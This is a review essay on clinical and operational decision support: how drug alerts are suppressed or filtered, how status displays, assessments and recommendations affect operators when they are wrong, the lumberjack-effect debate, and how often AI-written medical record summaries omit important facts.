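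Doctors can harm patients by wrongly overriding alerts. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Amato, Seger and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. Some of the alerts doctors dismissed were therefore worth heeding, and removing those alerts would not have prevented the injuries.

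### Trials of ranking and removing drug alerts

Ranking alerts by severity seems to make doctors accept more of them. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia, Gorman and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same table of interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and its doctors accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, but only because the software wouldn't let them proceed otherwise. They also accepted more of the moderately severe alerts than doctors at the other hospital did, which is stronger evidence because they were free to override those. But the hospitals may have differed in many other ways that could explain these results.

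*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of a nearly unavoidable block on ordering warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of alerts with the block, compared with 14% of alerts with the usual warning. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

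The best evidence for removing alerts comes from *The Effect of Computerised Decision Support Alerts Tailored to Intensive Care* (Bakker, Klopotowska, Dongelmans and colleagues, 2024), a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different, randomly chosen times from standard drug interaction alerts to a set that left out combinations experts had judged low-risk in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

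This result shows that people responded better to the alerts that remained, which can't be learned from alarm counts. But the trial measured dangerous prescriptions and was not designed to count rare injuries from drug combinations whose alerts the units had removed. Removing alerts is also safer in intensive care than elsewhere, because staff constantly monitor patients' hearts and blood.

Hospitals usually buy the table of dangers from a supplier, and a committee of doctors and pharmacists decides what to turn off. The software logs every override so the committee can review them later. But if it turns a rule off completely, the log no longer shows when the alert would have appeared. A hospital can avoid this by letting the rule run silently and recording the result.

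Alerts can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman, McEvoy and colleagues, 2016) describes a Boston hospital where software reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. Somebody changed the drug's internal code without updating the rule that triggered the reminder. The reminder stopped appearing for new patients, and nobody noticed for years.

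### Rules written in advance and filters that learn

Unlike a committee's rule, which applies to every patient it covers, a machine-learned filter can decide case by case, using the patient's record, the order and the doctor's past responses. In *The Potential for Leveraging Machine Learning to Filter Medication Alerts*, Liu, Kawamoto, Del Fiol and colleagues (2022) tested this on a year of alerts at University of Utah Health, training models on about 3.5 million alerts to predict which ones doctors would act on. Doctors and pharmacists had agreed that a filter should hide fewer than 1% of the alerts doctors would act on. The best model could remove 54% of all alerts within this limit.

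Doctors had acted on about 19% of the alerts the filter would still show. Applied to the whole year, these figures imply roughly 310,000 useful alerts, of which the filter would hide about 3,100. It would hide 1.9 million alerts in total, so by this measure, only about one in 600 hidden alerts would be a mistake.

The main weakness is the measure of success. The model learned what doctors did, and the kidney alerts show that doctors often override good advice. A filter trained on such data would learn to hide the alerts that doctors wrongly ignore, and this would count as a success in the test. Liu and colleagues also tested the filter on past records, so the result doesn't show whether doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts, as they did in the Dutch trial.

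Rules written in advance are cruder than learned filters. The Dutch units' rules couldn't account for one patient's unusual risk, and no plant's rules cover every accident. But operators can predict what such rules will hide. For example, pilots know that the A320 suppresses alerts about minor faults during take-off. A learned filter is harder to predict, and may alert a doctor about one patient but not about another who looks much the same.

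Rule-based and learned suppression also fail differently. A bad rule fails the same way every time its conditions occur. This can be disastrous, as on Flight 447, but once engineers find the mistake, they can correct it on every aircraft. A learned filter's mistakes may be scattered among thousands of patients with nothing obvious in common. Retraining the filter only on the alerts the hospital still shows can't correct these mistakes, because the wrongly hidden alerts are missing from the data.

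A hospital could recover some of that evidence by showing a random 1% of the alerts that the filter would hide. At Utah's volume, that would be about 19,000 alerts a year, and doctors would act on about 31 if the filter performed as it did in the test. If they acted on 60, the hospital would know that something had changed. The sample would be too small to reveal a problem with one rarely used drug. It would also miss good alerts that doctors override, so pharmacists would have to review some of the hidden alerts.

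The methods can also be combined. A committee could choose which alerts the filter may never hide, and the model could sort the rest. The protected alerts could include kidney alerts until doctors respond to them better. The software could move the alerts it rates lowest to a list beside the order instead of deleting them. Doctors would then face fewer interruptions, and a pharmacist checking the order could still read those alerts.

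## Should the system show data, an assessment or a recommendation?

When a doctor orders a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, the software can show the latest blood test (data), state that the dose is too high (an assessment) or propose half the dose (a recommendation). All three may come from the same readings, but they differ in how much thinking they leave to the doctor and in what tends to happen when the software is wrong.

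The air-defence officer's display could likewise list Track 31's speed, altitude and radar, label it "probably hostile", or tell her to warn the aircraft by radio. Since 1990, several experiments have compared such displays, usually with software designed to be wrong some of the time.

### Status displays and command displays

Crocoll and Coury published an early comparison of status information and recommendations in 1990. Participants in a simulated air-defence task had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid gave them either status information about a target or a recommendation on how to identify it. Both kinds of aid made mistakes. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports that mistaken recommendations hurt performance more than mistaken status information did.

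Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, ran a similar test with 27 pilots. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tailplane, and the pilot needs to know which. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the type of icing, and nine had a command display that also gave instructions on how to respond.

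Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, and the loss in performance was greatest with the command display. Unfamiliar icing conditions also increased the loss. The pilots could feel how the aircraft was moving, which gave them some evidence against the wrong advice, but they often followed the display anyway. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is a reasonable reading, though a wrong status display was still worse than none, and each group had only nine pilots.

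Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied both the kind of aid and its reliability. Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. They had one of four aids:

- The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them.
- The low decision aid listed all the pairings in order of priority.
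- The medium decision aid showed the best three.
- The high decision aid showed only the best one.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a comparison of an information aid with three decision aids that were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and the benefit grew as the aids went from showing information to recommending the single best choice. Correct advice from the decision aids also made people significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

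The full list in order of priority therefore did harm too. It hardly counts as advice on the earlier scale of automation, because it offers every option. But its order showed people which pairing the software ranked highest, and that was apparently enough to cause harm.

Accuracy also fell more when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People had less reason to doubt the better aid, so they were less likely to catch its mistakes. Improving a recommender from 60% to 80% correct halves the wrong recommendations, but probably won't halve the wrong decisions that follow from them.

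Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat these results as support for the advice, based on the four-stage model, to automate information more heavily than decisions. But the people who coped well with the information aid could see the pairings, so the result doesn't show that they would cope as well with a filter that hid some of them. The list also had less room for error, because it gave distances without favoring any pairing.

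### Why a wrong recommendation can cost more

Suppose the software mistakes an airliner for a fighter. If it labels Track 31 "probably hostile", the officer still has to decide what to do, so she will probably check the aircraft's range, its course and whether anyone has warned it. Any of these may strike her as odd for a fighter. If the software instead recommends warning Track 31 off, she can act without checking any of them.

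A recommendation also contains judgements that an assessment leaves open. To recommend a warning over waiting, the software must put a value on each outcome, such as the harm of provoking a harmless pilot. The officer may disagree with those values, but she won't see them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that people given a recommendation may stop thinking of actions the software didn't propose.

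Memory may also play a part. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they are shown, which psychologists call the generation effect. An officer who has chosen each action during the last ten minutes will understand the current situation better than one who has approved a series of suggestions, and she will need that understanding if the software fails.

Recommendations can also be wrong more often than assessments. If a system assesses the situation correctly 90% of the time and picks the right action in 90% of those cases, its recommendations will be right about 81% of the time, plus the few cases where a wrong assessment happens to lead to the right action.

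None of this makes recommendations a bad choice in general. Take some invented figures for an aid that is right 80% of the time:

| Aid | Good decisions when it is right | Good decisions when it is wrong | Good decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Recommendation | 95% | 40% | 84% |

The recommendation leads to fewer errors overall, and with these figures it would do so at any reliability above two-thirds. Out of 100 decisions, it leads to 4 errors when the aid is right and 12 when the aid is wrong, compared with 12 and 8 for the assessment. The assessment becomes the better choice if an error made when the aid is wrong does more than twice as much harm as one made when it is right. This could easily be the case in air defence, where the software is most likely to be wrong about unusual aircraft.

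The figures hold the 40% fixed as reliability changes, which makes the recommendation look better than it is, because people in the battlefield experiment were worse at catching errors when the aid was more reliable.

### Routes suggested by a computer

A recommendation can also change what people look at. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots think aloud while rerouting a flight around bad weather in four cases. All the pilots had the same weather maps and could sketch a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Ten pilots had only this sketching tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route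 at the start of each case.

In the first case, all 30 pilots flew north of a line of thunderstorms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the computer's route, which passed close to the forecast position of the storms. Of the 10 who sketched their own, only two chose that route, and six chose one that stayed further away.

Layton and colleagues attribute this to how the pilots worked. Pilots who sketched one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where they could turn toward their destination. There they saw how near the storm was and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots who got a complete route from the computer judged it on a national map, where it looked fine. Both routes were acceptable, so this case shows that the suggestion influenced the pilots but not that it did harm. The designers hadn't predicted the result, because they hadn't considered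 uncertainty in that forecast either.

The computer's suggestion helped in the second case. A southern route looked attractive on the radar map but had strong headwinds, took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Four of the ten sketchers chose it, while nineteen of the other twenty pilots went north. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map.

The third case was designed so that the computer could suggest a risky route. Thunderstorms covered a wide area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the computer treated the forecast as certain. If asked to avoid all turbulence and rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge.

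| Tools | Chose the eastern route | Worked out routes on both sides of the storms |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nearly everyone in the bottom row's group explored an alternative, so blind trust doesn't explain their result. Several worked out a western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and went back to the computer's route. They kept the computer's route because they hadn't tested it as hard as the alternative. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better.

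Layton and colleagues stress that a design led 40% of pilots to a poor plan. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. One pilot who sketched routes without a suggestion from the system chose the same route, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four pilots against one in about 30% of such comparisons. The pilots' own commentary is better evidence of the effect. The unaided pilots also had trouble, and one of them flew round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

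Making pilots ask for a suggestion did little to prevent overreliance on it. In the first case, nine out of ten took the computer's route whether or not they had asked for it. A "suggest a route" button may therefore do less to keep people thinking than designers hope, at least when people press it before studying the map.

### When the diagnosis settles what to do

A wrong assessment can do as much harm as a wrong recommendation if the operator's action follows directly from it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the system by hand for the minute it took.

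One group of 14 students had no aid. A second group had an aid that named the fault. The third group's aid also listed actions to take, and the fourth group's aid carried out the actions itself once the student agreed. The researchers warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis, which they could do by opening the relevant readings.

When the aids worked, students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without an aid. Adding a list of actions to the diagnosis made almost no difference. Students took about 28 seconds to order a repair whether or not the aid listed actions, and 21 seconds when the aid would carry out the actions itself.

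After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

| Aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, and carries out the actions | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the 14 students with no aid got the same fault wrong. Having an aid therefore made a large difference, but the kind of aid did not, probably because each fault had its own repair. A student who accepted the diagnosis had nothing left to decide, whereas people in the battlefield task who had only the list of pairings still had to compare them.

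Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues call this looking without seeing, and distinguish it from not checking at all and from noticing a contradiction but discounting it. The students' error counts against the view that operators are safe as long as they can reach the raw data, since these students had reached it on a screen designed for that purpose.

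Seeing an aid fail may help people avoid relying on it too much. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same simulator, in which people who had seen the aid fail during training relied on it less. In their own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did.

At the end, the researchers also took the aids away, so everyone had to work by hand again. Students who had used either of the first two aids controlled the system better than they had at the start, presumably from practice. Students whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse. The researchers detected no harm from adding recommendations to the diagnosis.

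Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern with 36 people operating a simulated robotic arm. One form of automation drew a line showing the path the arm should take, and another steered the arm along it. Both improved performance when they worked correctly, and automatic steering improved it more. Later, the software used the wrong coordinates and drew a line that led into a table. People steering by hand did only slightly worse with the bad line, while those with automatic steering did much worse. This supports caution about letting a machine act, but the study compared only information and action, without testing a recommendation.

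### What the meta-analysis measured

Automation that helps more when it works tends to do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case for the effect mainly on the 2014 meta-analysis.

The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported how large their effects were, so the analysts worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the aids from least to most automated and the results from worst to best, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. It measures how consistently, across every pair of aids, the more automated one had the better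 result.

The correlation between degree of automation and routine performance averaged +.51 over 16 experiments. The correlation with performance after the automation broke down averaged −.34 over nine experiments, and the correlation with situation awareness was −.29. The result for breakdowns is less secure than the one for routine performance. It is statistically significant in a test for a decline only (*p* = .03), but a test for a change in either direction would give about .06.

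The correlations were most striking in six experiments in which some aids only analysed information and others also helped to select an action: +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis therefore placed a critical boundary between assessment and recommendation, and advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

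The −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, the 2012 life-support experiment and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers. The six also include Cummings and Mitchell's 2007 experiment on supervising several drones.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification (1990) | +.71 | No entry |
| In-flight icing (2001) | +1.00 | No entry |
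| Battlefield engagement (2007) | +.84 | No entry |
| Supervising drones (2007) | 0 | No entry |
| Same researchers as life support (2011) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Life support (2012) | +.91 | −.82 |

(The plain average of the first column is about +.74, somewhat above the reported +.68.)

The −.82 also doesn't show where the boundary lies. The life-support experiment had three aids and so three pairs to compare. After the breakdown, the two less automated groups tied and the most automated group did worse than either, which gives two pairs in the wrong direction and one tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is

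−2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ −.82.

In the actual data, performance did not drop until the aid carried out actions. If it had dropped as soon as the aid recommended actions, and stayed at that level when the aid also carried them out, there would still be two pairs in the wrong direction and one tie, so tau would still be −.82. Tau therefore can't be used to tell whether the harm starts with recommending or with acting.

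"Breakdown" also covered only cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do its job by hand, not cases where it kept running and gave wrong advice. The three experiments that found wrong recommendations worse than wrong status information (on aircraft identification, icing and battlefield engagement) therefore count only toward routine performance. The −.90 doesn't include them, although they are the best evidence for a boundary between assessing and recommending.

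Good evidence from many tasks shows that more automation helps in routine operation. It is also fairly clear that people struggle when a highly automated system suddenly stops. But the −.90 figure does not prove that recommendations are dangerous, because it comes from two laboratory experiments by one team and concerns a different kind of failure.

### Nuclear operators and a valve that stuck

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four experiments that used other people, such as airline pilots and air traffic controllers. The correlations with routine performance in these experiments were −.82, 0, 0 and +1, which show no pattern. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers had a correlation for performance after a breakdown, and it was zero.

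They also reported their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator with four levels of procedure automation. More automation made no difference to task performance or workload, but it greatly improved situation awareness. In a 2019 paper that seems to describe the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

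Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment hadn't properly tested the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the aid fails. The software helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the software kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more automation might help them more.

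This objection is strong, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about wrong advice. The result is still useful because operators have to deal with faulty equipment as well as faulty software, and a plant manager would want to know that automated procedures didn't leave crews less able to handle a stuck valve.

The reply's second point is that the researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were at that moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and may answer largely from general knowledge of the plant. Situation awareness therefore rose in one sense, but perhaps not in the sense that operators need when an aid misleads them.

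Wickens and colleagues also point out that operators rated themselves as more "out of the loop" with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance didn't get worse. Both positions are defensible, since the ratings may indicate a problem that a few scenarios didn't expose, or may only reflect that the operators had less to do.

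With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate loss of performance. The meta-analysis could have missed such losses too, because it scored every nonsignificant difference as a tie, however few people had taken part.

The last objection is that the lumberjack effect compares routine performance with performance after a failure, but the 2019 paper says the study had no measure of routine performance. This seems to conflict with the earlier article, whose table lists a zero for the new experiment under routine performance.

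Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work settings, and they seem right. In the nuclear experiment, trained crews used more automated procedures without handling plant faults noticeably worse. In the laboratory experiments, people who had learned a task within hours or days did badly when a capable aid stopped working. Of the experiments discussed here, only the icing one gave professionals both wrong assessments and wrong recommendations in their own kind of work.

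### Showing context beside a recommendation

If recommendations do harm because people can't tell when to doubt them, showing what the advice depends on should reduce the harm. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* tests this idea. Seventeen people had to reassign surveillance aircraft and sensors quickly when a mission changed. The study compared working by hand, using a tool that recommended new routes, and using a similar tool that also displayed the factors affecting how far its recommendations could be trusted. The recommendations were right 80% of the time.

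People covered more of the area they had to watch with the tool than by hand, provided the tool was right. Their performance suffered when it was wrong, and displaying context reduced only some of the loss. The sample was small, at 17 people.

Context of this kind differs from an explanation of how the software reached its answer. For Track 31, the explanation might list the aircraft's high speed, low altitude and position off its route, while the context might be a note that the radar has had trouble measuring altitude for the past hour. An officer may find the explanation convincing because it lists the same readings that led the software to the wrong answer. The note gives her a reason to doubt the altitude reading.

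Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a larger test by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues in air traffic control. Controllers usually see aircraft from above on a flat radar map, which shows climbs and descents poorly. The experimental software detected aircraft on conflicting paths and recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb. Half of the 48 participants, all of whom had air traffic control experience, also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side.

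The recommendations were correct for several blocks of traffic, and then one sent an aircraft into the path of another. On that trial, participants without the side view resolved far fewer conflicts than they had when the recommendations were correct. The side view prevented most of this drop, but it helped only a little when the recommendations were correct. Participants who had it also answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

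This is encouraging because the side view did not worsen routine performance. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", since the usual way to protect people from bad advice is to automate less, which gives up some of the benefit. The display also showed the raw data behind the advice in a form that made the error visible, because a controller could see the recommended climb crossing another aircraft's path. The students in the life-support experiment also had raw data, but they had to open several readings and work out what the combination meant.

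The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the basis for a recommendation from the effect of having a better picture of the sky. Wickens also notes that it didn't include wrong assessments, so it can't show whether a recommendation with a side view is safer than an assessment with one. For a designer who needs recommendations anyway, that comparison matters less than the finding that a well-chosen picture beside the advice can help most operators catch the first serious error in it.

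### Setting out several options

A display can also show the leading options together and leave the choice to the operator. Layton and colleagues suggest that the flight-planning computer should find the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single best route. To choose between them, the pilot would have to look at the weather along both, and might then notice that one depends on an uncertain forecast. They present this as a way to combine the computer's search ability with the pilot's judgement, but they did not test it.

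They also warn that pilots may consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is poor. The battlefield experiment partly supports this worry, because a list of the best three options did not protect people from the software's ranking errors. But that list was in order of preference, and all its options came from the same ranking, whereas two routes on opposite sides of a storm differ in a way that the pilot can see and has reason to think about.

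For Track 31, the display might list a radio warning, a warning with radar, and waiting as options, and show the evidence for and against each, much as the Navy's basis-for-assessment module did for its assessments of aircraft. Organizing the evidence by action would also show considerations that an assessment leaves out. A radio warning has few drawbacks and may get an answer, while a radar warning may provoke a pilot who meant no harm. Waiting keeps both options open, but only until the aircraft reaches a certain range.

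Such a display can mislead through its layout. If it gave one line each to the Iranian F-4s' radar lock, which suggested attack, and their wasteful use of radar, which suggested harassment, the two clues would look equally strong, although the second was much stronger. The designer could show the difference with bars of different lengths, as in Liebhaber and Feher's display, but then the officer depends on the software's weights as well as its facts.

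The display also can't list evidence the software doesn't have, such as the note on the whiteboard. An empty line under each option would let the crew add what they know and would at least remind them that the list may be incomplete.

How much of this is practical depends on how much time the operator has. A pilot with seconds to avoid a collision can't use columns of reasons, but the flight planners had many minutes, and so do most doctors adjusting a dose. When people have that much time, the software could show the readings and its assessment first, then offer a recommendation after the person has entered a provisional choice. A pilot who has already sketched a route west of the storms could then compare it with the computer's route to the east.

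## What changes when a learned model selects or summarises the information?

A learned model scores items with weights set by training on thousands of past examples, and nobody records why a reading counts towards the score. People chose the weights in Liebhaber and Feher's threat score, so an officer who disagrees with one can argue with whoever chose it. A language model that summarises the items also replaces them with new prose.

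### Learning relevance from what people did before

A learned ranker needs old cases and a record of what somebody did with each item. Developers usually build it in four steps:

1. They label each item 1 if it counted as relevant in the old case and 0 if it didn't.
2. They describe each item in numbers, such as its age, its type and the words it contains.
3. They train a formula that turns those numbers into a probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts the formula's weights until relevant items tend to get high probabilities and the rest get low ones.
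4. In a new case, the software calculates the probability for every item, sorts the items and shows the top of the list.

The first step matters most, because "relevant" can only mean what the label measured.

Clicks are the easiest labels to collect, but they depend on what the old display showed. Suppose officers look at 90% of the tracks in first place on a list and 5% of those in place 27, and click on 40% of the tracks they look at. They click on 36% of all tracks in first place and 2% of those in place 27. A model trained on these clicks would treat the first group as 18 times as relevant, although the officers found both equally interesting. Engineers can correct this by dividing each click rate by the chance that an officer looked at the track, which gives 40% for both groups. This correction doesn't work for tracks that a filter hid, because officers had no chance to look at them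 and so clicks can't show whether they mattered.

Labels can also come from outcomes, such as whether a patient died. Suppose doctors urgently treat nearly everyone with a dangerously high potassium level, and most survive. A model trained only on deaths might rank the potassium result low, because treatment prevented many of the deaths that would otherwise have followed it.

A third source is what experts chose to write down. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the doctors' own summaries of the stays. The model classified about 6% of the sentences as directly stated in the summaries, 31% as indirectly reflected and the rest as left out. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a doctor would include. Given one included and one omitted sentence from a new admission,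 it ranked the included one higher about 83% of the time.

That figure measures agreement with labels from another model. Two clinicians also labelled 300 of the sentences. They agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well with the language model (0.45 and 0.41).

Doctors' notes are an imperfect standard too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found material discrepancies in every one. In the larger of its two collections of notes, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A ranker trained on such notes can learn to leave out what doctors habitually leave out, much as a learned filter for drug alerts can learn to hide the kidney warnings that doctors wrongly ignore.

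### One record and its summary

Suppose a 74-year-old woman spends four days in hospital, and her record has six entries. INR is a blood test that measures how slowly blood clots, and a higher value means she bleeds more easily. Her target is 2 to 3.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | Fever and confusion. Urine infection. |
| Monday 09:40 | Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and amlodipine for blood pressure. INR 2.4. |
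| Monday 11:00 | Start trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for seven days. |
| Wednesday 10:00 | No fever. Confusion gone. Heart rate and blood pressure steady. |
| Thursday 16:20 | Pharmacist: INR 4.6. No warfarin tonight. Repeat INR on Friday before any further dose. |
| Thursday 17:00 | Well. Home this evening. Finish the antibiotic. |

A language model writes this summary for her family doctor:

> A 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure was admitted with a urinary infection. She improved on antibiotics and went home on Thursday to complete the course. Her long-term conditions remained stable on her usual medicines.

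The summary leaves out the pharmacist's entry, the only one that requires the family doctor to act on Friday. It also combines Monday's list of medicines with Wednesday's observations into a statement that the patient's conditions were stable. That fairly describes her heart rate and blood pressure, but a doctor could easily take it to cover her warfarin.

The summary also replaces the name of an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect with "antibiotics", and replaces warfarin with "usual medicines". A doctor who saw both names might have suspected the interaction and ordered an INR test even without the pharmacist's entry. A doctor relying on the summary would probably tell the patient to keep taking her tablets.

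A filtered map can carry a label such as "30 hidden", but a written summary has no visible gap where an entry is missing, and its fluency makes it look complete. The language model writes the summary word by word from the whole record, so the software usually has no separate list of chosen entries to display. The family doctor can't tell whether the model left out the INR result, merged it into "stable", or never received it.

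### How often AI summaries leave something out

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a tool in Epic, a widely used records system. One summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered did.

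Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) studied 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which 11 physicians at a 24-bed hospital unit received AI drafts by email every morning for ten weeks. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared AI ward-round records for poisoned patients with physicians' records.

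| Source | Omissions | Invented statements |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) | In 47% of summaries | In 42% |
| Kahl and colleagues | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Stanford University | In 25% of summaries | In 2% |
| Poisoning records, GPT-5.1 | 1.45 per record | 0.24 per record |
| Poisoning records, physicians | 0.68 per record | 0.28 per record |

Omissions outnumber inventions in every row, but the rates can't be compared across rows because the researchers counted different things. Omission counts based on readers' comments are probably too low, since a reader notices an omission only if she knows the record or checks it.

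The Epic tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so some omissions came from notes that didn't fit. Newer models can read far more but still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 admissions and asked two clinicians to judge ten possible omissions from each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. The clinicians were given short AI-written explanations of each item and saw no decoys, which may have made them too ready to agree. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

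Doctors also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters rated the AI's summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had fewer important omissions. A hospital should therefore compare an AI summary with what its doctors would otherwise write or read, not with a perfect summary.

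Most omissions do little harm. TechTarget quotes the Stanford researchers' finding that omissions "did not alter immediate management decisions" and that physicians could identify them on review. In the most serious case, the summary reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but not that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent a different infection. One physician expected the omission to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

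### Effects on clinicians' work and decisions

An omission matters only if it changes what somebody does, and few studies measure that. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool at Duke University that searches a patient's record and links every claim to its source. Twenty clinicians and other staff each worked through ten cases, five with the tool and five with the record alone. The tool cut the average time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Senior physicians who didn't know which cases were done with the tool scored the work from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The tool met the trial's standard, which allowed a drop of less than half a point on each score.

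That is good evidence about typical work but weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the tool leaves out a result like the INR of 4.6 in one case out of a hundred, and the score for that case falls from 9 to 2. The average drops by only 0.07, and even seven such cases in a hundred would lower it by less than half a point. The participants also had instructions to verify their work, which busy staff may not always do.

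The Stanford physicians believed they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial that assigns 284 physicians to Epic's tool or to usual care and focuses on their mental workload. Reducing that workload is a real benefit, but a summary can also make work feel easier by hiding a difficult fact.

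*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied decisions in medical emergencies, such as whether a patient needed a transfusion or neurosurgery. Clinicians had no AI support, an AI synthesis of the information, or a synthesis with a recommendation. The type of support affected accuracy overall (*p* = 0.01), but the synthesis alone was not significantly better than no support (*p* = 0.33). Clinicians who waited until the final decision period to settle on an answer were right 65% of the time with the synthesis and 55% without AI. The synthesis may therefore help people who take time to read it, though the clinicians chose when to answer.

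In Kenya, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 clinics where a language model gave advice inside the medical record. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. Clinicians changed their notes after only 38% of all visits, so they do not seem to have ignored bad advice more readily than good. But the tool also helped remove a risk from the clinician's first draft in 118 visits. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how serious the two sets of errors were.

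### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Software can also withhold its advice in cases where the person would do better alone. Suppose a person is right with probability *h*, the software is right with probability *a*, and the person adopts its answer a fraction *f* of the time, whether or not it is correct. Showing the advice changes the chance of a right decision by

*f*(*a* − *h*).

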